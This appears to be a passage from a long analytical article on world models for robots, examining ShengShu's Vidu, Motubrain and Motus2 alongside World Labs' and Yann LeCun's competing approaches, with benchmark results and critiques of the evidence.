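Luo's position is consistent if these products are stages on the way to something else. But by the company's own standard, Vidu, the product with the customers, is not a general world model, although ShengShu presented it in April as part of one. Motubrain comes closer because it can predict video and produce actions together. 亿邦动力网 describes a single model that can produce video for a film-maker or commands for a robot. The Motubrain report documents only a robot model that started from Vidu's parameters and was then trained separately.

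### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs, the company of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, starts from a loop that robotics researchers have used for decades. An agent takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent sees part of the new state and acts again. "State" here means a complete description of every object, with its position, speed and other properties. World Labs then sorts world models by the part of the loop they produce:

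- A renderer produces observations, usually pixels for people to look at.
- A simulator produces the state itself, in a form that a computer program can calculate with.
- A planner produces actions.

Vidu is a renderer on this scheme, and Motubrain is mainly a planner. The Motus paper defines a world model as one that predicts future frames from actions. Such a model is also closest to a renderer, because it outputs pictures. Given a push of 15 centimetres, it shows the cup going over the edge, while a simulator would output the cup's position and speed at each moment.

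World Labs considers the simulator the most important of the three, because appearance and the consequences of an action both follow from the state. Renderers aim to look plausible, and World Labs argues that nobody should rely on them to design a building or train a robot. It also has a product to sell here. Its Marble model turns text, images or video into 3D scenes with solid surfaces that a physics engine can use. (World Labs announced in September that it was joining the chipmaker AMD.)

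World Labs' position is closer to ShengShu's than the labels suggest. World Labs also expects a single model to do all three jobs eventually, and it accepts that robotics labs have shown, at least in concept, that a trained video generator can be the base for predicting futures and actions together. It still objects that training a model to make beautiful pictures can reduce the precision that a robot needs.

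A few Chinese groups combine approaches instead of choosing one. In July, a company founded by Fudan University professor Zhang Lihua released Fysiverse, which uses a physics engine to calculate what will happen and then a generative model to draw it. The generative model doesn't have to learn mechanics, but someone has to supply the engine with each object's shape, weight and friction.

### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

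Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, objects to the method rather than the goal. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) argues that generative models work badly on camera data because much of it is unpredictable. When a cup falls off a table, the useful prediction is that it will land on the floor and probably break, but a video generator also has to draw every splinter and reflection.

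LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, its abstract state, and a second network predicts the later state from the present one. In the version for robots, training reduces

‖ predictor(state now, action) − state later ‖²

The error measures the difference between two states, so the network never has to produce a picture, and the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. But the encoder could also give every frame the same state, which would make the error zero. Developers have to add something to the training to prevent that.

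The best evidence for this approach on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun. They trained a model on more than a million hours of video, then added actions using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In two labs that were not in the training data, the model controlled robot arms that picked up and moved objects in roughly 65% to 80% of trials. Planning each action took 16 seconds, which is far too slow for most work, though a video generator used in the same way took four minutes. The tasks were also much simpler than Motubrain's.

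AMI Labs researchers have since worked on longer plans. In October they released a version with three levels, in which each higher level predicts further ahead than the one below and gives it a subgoal. This raised success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%, according to French Tech Journal (2026). The maze tests how well a model plans a long route, but it doesn't test physical skills such as judging how hard to grip a cup.

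ShengShu accepts part of LeCun's argument. Wang Zeyuan, who runs its world-model work, told 亿邦动力网 that a robot doesn't need to predict how every hair will move, though a film needs that detail. Wang also agreed that people don't imagine scenes pixel by pixel, since someone picturing their front door sees an outline and not the grain of the wood. ShengShu chose video anyway because a start-up has to limit its risk as well as its costs, and Wang considers JEPA immature and possibly more expensive to develop in the end.

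That is a good business reason, particularly for a company that can sell the video, but it doesn't show that generating pixels helps the robot. In the experiment described earlier, Yu and colleagues replaced future frames with compact descriptions of them, and the success rate did not fall. But LeCun's objection is weaker against diffusion than against older methods, because a diffusion model can generate one sharp possibility at a time instead of a blur of all of them. Unpredictable detail still takes up capacity and computing time, but it doesn't make prediction impossible.

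### Predictors, simulators and evolvers

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 400 works and proposed a three-level scale that doesn't depend on video. At level 1, a predictor estimates the next step. At level 2, a simulator chains these steps into a longer sequence that depends on the actions taken and follows the laws of its domain. At level 3, an evolver gathers new evidence and revises itself when its predictions keep failing.

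A predictor might correctly predict how a cup on a wet table will move in the next tenth of a second. A simulator could compare two pushes from start to finish and reject the one that would send the cup onto the floor. If cups kept sliding further than an evolver predicted, it would try a few more pushes, infer that the table was slippery and update its model.

Chu and colleagues measure a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. They say four abilities separate it from an ordinary predictor: producing a long sequence, responding correctly to a changed action, respecting constraints, and working in a loop with an agent. Vidu clearly has only the first ability. Motubrain has worked in a loop with real robots, but ShengShu hasn't published a direct test of whether the model responds correctly to a changed action.

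*WorldFoundry* (2026) is stricter still, counting a generative system as a world model only if it keeps a lasting state, changes that state in response to interventions, and corrects it from new observations. A model that produces excellent images but loses track of a cup hidden behind a cereal box fails the first condition.

*Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, supports ShengShu's side of the dispute by treating a video generator as a hidden simulation with a renderer attached. It describes four generations of video models, the last of which is a world model, built on a video generator, that is physically plausible, interactive in real time and able to plan. The hidden simulation may be inaccurate, however. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines world models as internal simulators that learn the structure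 and dynamics of an environment. The pictures a generator produces aren't enough to establish that it has learned either.

### What video records and what it leaves out

ShengShu's case for starting from video depends on three claims: a huge amount of video shows motion and cause and effect, a model that predicts video well must have learned the regularities behind it, and adding actions then lets the model use that knowledge for control.

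Zhu made the first claim when ShengShu launched Motubrain, saying that video "naturally captures time, space, motion, causality, and physical dynamics at scale", according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ShengShu unveils Motubrain world action model for robotics*. This is right about time and motion but only partly right about causality, because a camera doesn't record force, weight or friction. A full travel mug looks the same as an empty one until somebody lifts it, but a robot has to choose its grip before lifting.

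Speakers from six Chinese companies working on world models for robots discussed this problem at a forum in Shanghai in July. Two of them, Xia Zhongpu and Wang Hao, said they were 90% confident that a video-only approach without physical signals had serious problems as a way to understand the physical world, according to 虎嗅网's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026). The speakers agreed that the industry should train models for the physical world from scratch and include force and touch. Their companies compete with ShengShu for robot customers, so their views call for some caution. But Zhu's own group concedes the main point in the Motus2 paper. Bi and colleagues write that vision alone often can't show whether a fingertip is slipping or a grasp has formed, and they add touch sensors.

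The lack of variety in people's behaviour is harder to fix. People handle a cup gently near the edge of a table, so ordinary footage contains few hard pushes there. A model could predict that footage very well by learning that cups near edges stay on the table, but it would then be wrong about the hard pushes a robot most needs to avoid. Recordings of failures and random movements fill some of this gap, and Motus used random arm movements for a related purpose, but somebody has to make those recordings with a robot.

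Wang Zeyuan estimates that a world model would need at least 10 million hours of video, and perhaps 100 million or more, to get as far as today's language models. A hundred million hours is more than 11,000 years of continuous footage, and hundreds of times the size of the Internet video collections that the Vidar paper described. Wang expects little help from simulation, because what a robot learns there still transfers poorly to reality.

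### Whether predicting video requires physics

Researchers have tested the second claim most directly. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained diffusion models on simulated clips of simple objects that moved, fell and collided according to known laws, using up to 3 million clips for each kind of motion. Because they knew the laws, they could measure the error in each prediction exactly.

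For speeds and sizes within the training range, the predictions were almost perfect. Outside it, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither more clips nor bigger networks solved the problem. In one experiment, the model had seen only fast balls, moving left or right. When given the opening frames of a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. A model that had learned that a free ball keeps its velocity would not do that. Kang and colleagues concluded that the network was imitating the most similar training clips, and that it matched clips by colour first, then size, speed and shape.

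Another of their results is more encouraging for ShengShu. They built scenes from different combinations of objects and tested the model on combinations left out of its training data. When they raised the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of clips with abnormal physics fell from 67% to 10%. Adding new combinations helped much more than adding clips of the same ones. The networks were also small and trained only on these clips. A commercial generator's training data includes many ordinary scenes, such as a cup on a table, so the failures should matter most for rare events.

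In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues tested commercial video generators on real events. They filmed 66 scenes, including collisions, liquids and magnets, twice each from three angles, for a total of 396 clips. Each model received the start of a clip and had to generate the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real clips. A score of 100% means the prediction was as close to the real event as a second take was.

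The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0%, although its clips looked the most real. Another AI model, shown one real and one generated clip, correctly picked out Sora's only 55.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The comparison disadvantaged Sora, because it received a single frame, which can't show how fast a ball is moving, while VideoPoet received several. Even so, Sora is a clear example of a model that generates realistic video but predicts poorly what will happen.

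Those models are now old, and their successors have improved quickly at some related tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 that Veo 3 drew a correct path through a small maze within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. The scores from early 2025 therefore can't be used to judge Vidu Q3.

What a model learns to predict also seems to matter. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), again including LeCun, showed models pairs of clips in which one was impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and checked which clip produced the larger prediction error. On one test set, a JEPA model identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs, while a model that predicted pixels did little better than chance. On a second set, the JEPA model was right in only 62% of pairs. The pixel model was also not a modern video generator, so the experiment is weak evidence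 against Vidu.

These results support a weaker version of ShengShu's second claim. Learning to predict video often teaches a network how familiar things move, but the network doesn't have to learn a law that holds in unfamiliar cases, because it can also predict well by imitating similar clips. The WorldArena tests of 2026 are consistent with this, since a model's score for generating robot video was a poor predictor of how well it could plan.

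### The missing third dimension

World Labs also objects that renderers have no explicit understanding of 3D structure. Its example is a drone shot of a city in which every building looks flawless from above, but the streets become incoherent when somebody tries to drive through them.

The best reply is that a network can represent depth without anybody building it in. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg examined Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on flat pictures without depth measurements. They could estimate a scene's depth from the network's internal values with a simple formula, even early on, when the picture still looked like noise. Changing those values changed the layout of the finished picture, so the network was evidently using them. A network should learn more about depth from video than from still pictures, because near objects move across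 the view faster than distant ones when the camera moves.

A model's estimate of depth may be accurate enough for making a picture but too rough for guiding a robot's hand. A small cup nearby and a large cup further away can look the same to a single camera, and a gripper that closes 2 centimetres short misses the cup. Li, Michel and colleagues found this ambiguity in *PISA Experiments* (2025), where they gave video generators a picture of an object in mid-air and asked them to show it falling. Training an open model on a few thousand simulated falls improved it a great deal. But the same picture could show a near object with a short way to fall or a distant one with a long way to fall, and the model's range of falling times didn't match the true range.

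Two cameras remove most of the ambiguity, because the same object appears at slightly different positions in the two views:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between cameras ÷ distance to object

With cameras 6 centimetres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a cup 50 centimetres away shifts by 84 pixels between the two images, and one 52 centimetres away shifts by about 81. A network can learn to use a difference of that size. Bi and colleagues trained Motus2 on first-person footage from paired cameras. ShengShu's group therefore answers World Labs by collecting better video instead of building an explicit 3D model. This is reasonable for objects within reach, but it makes the first claim somewhat less appealing, since almost none of the video on the Internet comes from paired cameras.

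### From prediction to control

The third claim has the strongest evidence, though that evidence supports other approaches as much as ShengShu's. The experiment with Wan's parameters showed that robot models perform better when they start from a trained video generator than the same models do without that training. *V-JEPA 2* also used video training and a small amount of robot data to learn control, but without generating pixels. The Fast-WAM experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes during training, so a robot may not need to generate predictions of the future while it acts in familiar conditions.

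Zhu's group argues that actions shouldn't be an extra output attached to a finished simulator. Bi and colleagues call action "the causal interface" that connects a model's predictions to the physical world. This is a sensible answer to the problem of cautious people and cups near edges, because a robot that chooses a push and sees the result learns something it can't learn by watching. But if the model learns causes mainly by acting, ordinary video is only useful preparation, and the essential training data is the scarce robot data.

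ShengShu tries to make ordinary video more useful by estimating the missing actions. For first-person footage, it locates the hands with software that estimates depth and tracks the camera's position, according to 亿邦动力网, whose article relies mostly on information from the company. A robot can learn from these estimates where hands go, but not how hard they squeeze.

In one of ShengShu's demonstrations, a robot tried to lift meatballs out of a pot with a strainer, came up empty and tried again, although nobody had programmed it to retry. Wang explained that the robot had two continuations ready when it started to move, one for success and one for failure, and that it hadn't detected the failure by predicting the next frame. Viewers could easily overestimate the robot's imagination, because it looked as if it had predicted a full strainer and noticed the difference.

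Researchers could settle much of this dispute by testing whether a model's prediction changes correctly with the push. Wang Hao proposed this kind of "what if" prediction as a core measure at the July forum, but there is no accepted standard. 操 reported in December that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had reviewed 102 public tests for robots, world models and related fields. The academy found the tests fragmented, with some developers judging tests in which they also competed. It published its own set of tests and four leaderboards on 24 November.

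## August 2026: Motus2 and the attempt to close the loop

Motus2 is a model for two-armed robots with five-fingered hands. Its paper cites a technical report from August 2026, so the developers were still writing it that month. Luo unveiled the model in Shanghai on 10 September. In its press release, ShengShu Technology (2026) called Motus2 a "self-evolving general world model", using the name of the system that investors had funded in April.

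The paper lists its authors under Tsinghua and GensPI, which is almost certainly ShengShu's research team. DeepTech's *机器人开始学会“三思而后行”？* (2026) reports that ShengShu's researchers made Motus2 with Tsinghua. Tan, an author listed under both organisations, is head of world models and embodied AI at ShengShu, according to Tan's personal website. Neither source explicitly identifies GensPI as part of ShengShu.

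Motubrain's action format describes a gripper with a single number for how far it is open. Each hand in the Motus2 tests has 20 or 22 joint movements to control, so many more things can go wrong.

### Propose, simulate, score

Motus, which Bi and colleagues released in December 2025, could propose actions or predict their results, but it could not judge which result was better. 高 (2026) points out in *Motus2如何让世界模型形成反馈闭环* that a robot can predict a failure and still have no mechanism for avoiding it.

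Motus2 uses one set of parameters for three jobs. As a policy, it proposes a chunk of actions, A. As a simulator, it predicts the video that would follow, Z. As an evaluator, it gives that outcome a score, Y, for progress towards the goal. All three start from the same context, c, which contains recent camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints:

p(A, Z, Y | c) = p(A | c) · p(Z | c, A) · p(Y | c, A, Z)

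The middle factor has the same form as the definition of a world model, p(future frames | current frame, actions).

The equation is a rule of probability that holds for any three quantities in any order. Vidar, for example, generated the video first and worked out the actions from it. What is specific to Motus2 is the order, actions first, and the mask that enforces it. A mask fixes which tokens can draw on which others during attention:

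| Tokens | Context | Actions | Future video | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | yes | yes | no | no |
| Future video | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Score | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first row matters most during training, when the recorded future is in the same sequence as the actions that led to it. Without the mask, the policy could use a frame of the hand already gripping a bulb to infer the movement that got it there. Its training error would fall, but it would fail on a real robot, where that frame doesn't exist yet.

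Motus2 can, at least in principle, compare the results of two possible pushes, which Motubrain's fast version could not do because it had the opposite arrangement.

### One decision with a light bulb

高 gives the example of a robot screwing in a light bulb that has stopped turning smoothly. It could keep turning and perhaps strip the thread, adjust its grip and try again, or turn back half a turn to line up the thread. The scores in this table are invented:

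| Candidate | Predicted video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep turning | the bulb tilts and jams | −0.3 |
| Adjust the grip, then turn | the bulb straightens and sinks a little | 0.4 |
| Turn back half a turn | the bulb sits level but no deeper | 0.1 |

The policy generates its candidates from several different samples of noise, each of which produces a chunk of 48 actions lasting 1.6 seconds. The simulator generates a video for each chunk, and the evaluator scores the actions and video together. The robot carries out the chunk with the highest score, which in this example is the adjusted grip. It then discards the imagined videos, takes a new camera image and starts again. Starting from a real image each time keeps errors in the imagined video from building up.

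In practice, the candidates are random samples and may not include different strategies. If all of them keep turning, the robot can only choose the least bad one.

The imagined video is also only 1.6 seconds long, so the evaluator has to recognise a promising position well before the task is finished. It learns this from recordings. For a segment of a successful attempt, the target is

score = length of the segment / time left in the recording

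In a 20-second recording, a 1.6-second segment that starts at second 4 gets 1.6/16 = 0.1, and the last segment gets 1. Segments from failed attempts and segments of behaviour unrelated to the instruction get the same number with a minus sign. The formula penalises the end of a failed attempt most, which is sensible because many failed attempts begin well.

The developers replayed recorded attempts to see how the score changed over time. In one, the score reached 0.60 when the robot put a phone in a box, then fell to −0.26 after the robot repeatedly failed to close the lid. In another, the score dropped from 0.27 to −0.39 within two seconds when a cut lifted a reed instead of severing it. These changes make sense, but the evaluator was scoring real video of each segment. In planning, it has to score video that the simulator generates.

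### How scores change the policy

Planning picks the best of the policy's ideas and leaves the policy as it was. To improve the ideas themselves, the developers use the scores in a further round of training, a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Starting from a moment in a recording, the policy generates eight candidates, the simulator and evaluator score them, and each gets a weight:

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (score − average score) / standard deviation

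The program keeps the weight between 0 and 1. An average candidate gets 0.5, and one at least a standard deviation better than average gets 1.

The next step reuses the velocity target from ordinary diffusion training. The program adds noise to the candidate's actions, so that the true velocity is noise − actions. A slowly updated copy of the policy estimates this velocity as v_old, the current policy estimates it as v_new, and u is the difference, v_new − v_old. Training then reduces

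weight × ‖v_old + βu − true velocity‖² + (1 − weight) × ‖v_old − βu − true velocity‖²

where β is 0.1. With a weight of 1, only the first term remains, and it pulls the current policy towards the candidate. With a weight of 0, only the second remains, and it pushes the policy away. At 0.5, the two effects cancel and the loss is smallest when u is 0, so the policy stays where it was.

Motus2 uses failed attempts to train the simulator and the evaluator, but not the policy. A recording of a hand cross-threading a bulb shows the simulator what that movement does and gives the evaluator an example of a bad outcome, but a policy trained to imitate it would repeat the mistake. This makes good use of data that developers often throw away, and it partly addresses the lack of mistakes in ordinary footage, which shows people being careful.

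"Self-evolving" overstates what the tested system does. This training tries candidate actions only in the simulator, starting from recorded moments, and both the simulator and the evaluator stay frozen throughout. If cups kept sliding further than Motus2 predicted, nothing in the procedure would correct the prediction. An "evolver" on Chu and colleagues' scale has to make such corrections. A frozen evaluator also carries the risk that Ha and Schmidhuber found in 2018, when their network learned tricks that worked only in its simulated environment. Keeping each imagined sequence to a single chunk should limit this risk, as should adding one real expert action, with a weight of 1, to each group of eight candidates.

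### The data: 130,000 hours of hands at work

Motus2 was trained from Alibaba's Wan 2.2 5B, the video generator used in Motus. Motubrain had started from Vidu in April, but ShengShu's group went back to a competitor's free model for the system it calls a general world model. The Motus2 results are therefore evidence about video generators in general, not about Vidu.

The developers collected about 130,000 raw hours of egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. That is roughly three times the 44,000 hours used for *DreamDojo*, a robot world model whose developers called their dataset the largest of its kind. The total is only 1.3% of the 10 million hours that Wang Zeyuan considers the minimum for a world model to catch up with today's language models.

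| Stage | Data | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 112,500 hours from single cameras | video prediction only |
| 2 | about 17,400 hours from paired cameras, with hand movements | video and actions |
| Robot-domain training | more than 100 hours of robot recordings and matching human data | policy, simulator and evaluator |
| Fine-tuning | demonstrations of the task itself | policy |

One public dataset, Egocentric-100K, supplies 77% of the total. All the figures count hours before the developers removed fast body turns, tracking errors and stretches with both hands out of view, so the network trained on fewer hours.

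Motus dealt with the lack of recorded actions by inferring codes from the movement of pixels. Motus2 uses the positions of people's hands instead. For each frame, software finds 21 points on each hand and calculates the angles of a robot hand's 20 joints that would best reproduce its shape. When a fingertip comes close to the thumb, the calculation gives more weight to the fingertips than to the rest of the finger, because a small error there would spoil a pinch. The network can then learn from robot-style actions without a robot, but only in the 13% of the footage used in stage 2.

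The human data alone isn't enough, because human and robot hands differ in size and range of motion. Part of the robot-domain data therefore came from people doing tasks while wearing sensor gloves and wrist trackers. In that stage, 85% of training samples were used for the policy, 10% for the simulator and 5% for the evaluator, so a small share of the training went toward predicting the results of actions.

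### What more data does to the error

To measure the benefit of more data, the developers trained models on 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of paired-camera video. They tested how well each predicted people's hand movements in recordings it had not seen, and fitted a curve to the best results:

error ≈ 0.101 − 0.005 ln D

D is the number of hours of data and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of D lowers the error by 0.005 × ln 2, or about 0.0035. Increasing the data tenfold, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours, lowers the error from about 0.063 to 0.051, or by 18%.

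The largest dataset in this test is slightly bigger than the developers' listed total of 17,400 hours of paired-camera video. The difference may be due to rounding, and would move the last point on the curve by only 0.0007.

The trend can't continue forever, because the formula gives an error of zero at around 600 million hours and a negative error beyond that. The four data points span a tenfold range, which isn't enough to show where the trend will flatten. More important for a robot, the error measures how closely the model's average prediction matches what a person's hands did. A person might pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim. The average of the two grips could miss both, while a good grip on the rim would produce a large error whenever the person in the recording used the handle.

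As DeepTech also warns, the curve does not measure success on a real robot. A fall of 0.0035 could raise the success rate by ten percentage points or not at all. The developers could have tested this by fine-tuning each of the four models for a robot and counting successes. To support the argument that scale now drives progress, Zhu would need to show that success rates also rise with scale.

### Five tasks and two baselines at zero

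The main test consisted of five tasks on a real robot, with 20 trials each. A trial counted only if the robot completed the whole task. All four models had the same demonstrations for fine-tuning and differed in what they had learned before:

| Model | Place ball | Several fingers | Attach eraser | Screw in bulb | Put phone in box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
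| Wan, no egocentric training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wan with stages 1 and 2 | 60% | 35% | 90% | 55% | 15% | 51% |
| Motus2, with robot-domain training added | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 84% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. A robot with a true success rate of 14% would fail 20 trials in a row only about one time in 20, and each of the two baselines failed 100 trials.

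The zeros are still hard to interpret. Neither baseline worked in this set-up, but the scoring gives no credit for a ball that the robot picked up and then dropped, so it's unclear how close either came. The cause of the failures is also unclear. Pi-0.5 learned mostly on robots with simple grippers, so it may have needed more demonstrations to control 20 joints per hand. Or the developers may have made a mistake in adapting it, as seems to have happened in the simulated tests of Motus. A baseline that sometimes succeeded, or a model already built for robot hands, would have been a better comparison.

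Wan's score of zero bears directly on the idea of building a robot model from a video generator. Yu and colleagues had found that Wan's pretraining on web video helps a robot considerably on simulated tasks. Here, that pretraining and a set of demonstrations produced nothing usable, and the model also needed large amounts of footage of hands.

It is less clear what the model learned from the hands. Stage 1 uses video alone and stage 2 adds hand movements, but the developers tested only the two together. If stage 1 accounts for most of the 51%, a robot can learn a lot from watching video, and plenty more video is available. If stage 2 does, the useful data is the much smaller part with recorded movements. The comparison also lacks a model with the robot-domain training but without the egocentric stages, which would show how much of the 84% could have been reached with the last 100 hours alone.

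### Planning and policy updates

The developers tested self-improvement on the two tasks with the lowest scores, putting a phone in a box and handling objects with several fingers. With 20 trials of each, every version had 40 trials:

| Version | Phone | Several fingers | Average | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus2 | 60% | 70% | 65.0% | 26 of 40 |
| With planning | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 27 of 40 |
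| With policy updates | 65% | 80% | 72.5% | 29 of 40 |
| With both | 70% | 80% | 75.0% | 30 of 40 |

The 75% is lower than the 84% in the main test only because it leaves out the three easier tasks.

The improvement is four extra successes. With so few trials, the plausible range for the true success rate (a 95% confidence interval) is about 50% to 78% for the original model and about 60% to 86% for the full version. If both had a true success rate of 70%, the full version would still finish at least four successes ahead about one time in five.

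The developers used the same starting positions for every version, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. In the best case, the full version succeeded from four positions where the original failed, and never failed where the original succeeded. If the two versions were equally good, all four differences would favor the full version one time in 16. In the worst case, the full version succeeded from 14 positions where the original failed and failed from ten where it succeeded, which is much weaker evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 65% to 75% by the usual statistical standard, the developers would need about 330 trials of each version.

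Planning, the part that uses the world model while the robot acts, added one success in 40, both with and without the policy updates. It also requires a predicted video for every candidate. The policy updates added three successes, but some of that gain could come from the expert actions included in each group, which give the policy more practice at imitation. Running the same training with only the expert actions would have shown how much of the gain came from imitation.

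Even a convincing gain from planning wouldn't prove that the simulator is accurate. The evaluator receives the proposed actions as well as the predicted video, so it could learn that certain hand movements usually end well and rely little on the video. No experiment removed the video from the evaluator's input or compared the simulator's predictions for different actions with what really happened.

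### Memory and touch

Motus2 normally keeps only its last two chunks of observation, which cover about three seconds, so a robot that saw a block go under a cup ten seconds ago no longer has that information. The developers tried two fixes. One keeps every past frame, so the computation grows as the task goes on. The other keeps the first two and the latest four frames of the compressed video in full, and reduces each frame in between to eight tokens.

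In one task, the robot had to find a hidden block after the cups had moved. In the other, it had to press buttons according to an earlier cue. Keeping everything worked much better. In simulation, the success rate was 78% against 52%. On the real robot, it was 57.5% against 25% (23 successes against 10, each out of 40), a gap too large to put down to chance. The developers didn't run the normal three-second version on these tasks, so the experiment compares two kinds of memory but doesn't measure how much either one helps. Both versions took 50 noise-removal steps for each plan instead of the usual five, which would be slow in ordinary use.

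Touch sensing helps when a camera would show a problem too late. When a robot pulls one paper cup from a stack, a loose grip slips and a tight one brings the next cup along, and neither mistake is visible until it has happened. But running the full network for every new touch reading would take too long.

Motus2 divides the work. The main network removes most of the noise from a chunk of 48 actions and stops at a noise level of 0.2. A much smaller network then finishes the job in eight parts, each covering six actions or 0.2 seconds, and uses the latest touch readings just before the robot carries out each part:

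final actions = partly cleaned actions − 0.2 × estimated velocity

With touch, the success rate rose from 65% to 75% for pulling out a cup and from 55% to 70% for tearing a sheet off a paper roll. Across both tasks, successes rose from 24 to 29 out of 40 trials, which is encouraging but could be luck.

ShengShu had said in April that its general world model should handle touch, but Motubrain didn't. Motus2 does so only through this added network, while the main simulator still predicts only video. The developers name touch data as their main limitation. When the hand bends, a sensor glove can register pressure even though nothing is touching it. Robot hands also differ from human ones, often with longer little fingers, so one glove can't fit both, and recordings from people don't transfer to the robot. Motus2's 130,000 hours of footage can't make up for this, because a camera doesn't record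 pressure. The developers don't list the small number of trials or the baselines' scores of zero among the limitations.

### After Motus2

No outside group appears to have repeated these experiments by early December. ShengShu released its next robot model, Motubrain 2.0, in November and returned to Vidu as the starting point, according to 雷峰网's *直播 25 天训出一个模型，五项登顶，一群 00 后的 Physical AI 实验*. The model has 20 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 million hours of Internet video and 500,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, nearly four times the footage used for Motus2.

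ShengShu broadcast the 25 days of pretraining live and ran 5,624 valid trials on real robots during that time, so it can run the few hundred needed to settle the Motus2 question. Viewers could see the success rate fall early on. The team found that a batch of data had the labels for opening and closing the gripper swapped, so it discarded the model and started again from step 0.

Motubrain 2.0 also improves itself differently. A language model plans the task, and results from real attempts are used to improve the software around the action model. Motus2's policy updates lacked this real-world feedback, but the world model is no longer the part that learns from it.

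Motubrain 2.0 came first on RoboDojo, a public test of robot manipulation, with an average of 49.95 across four categories: generalisation, fine manipulation, long tasks and memory. Its score fell to 41.28 when a fifth category, open tasks, was included. If the five count equally, it scored only about 7 on open tasks, the category that sounds closest to general ability. Across all five, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.40 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 28.97. In April, ShengShu had justified its plan partly by the limits of language models in the physical world. Seven months later, a general-purpose language model scored within two points of ShengShu's best robot model.
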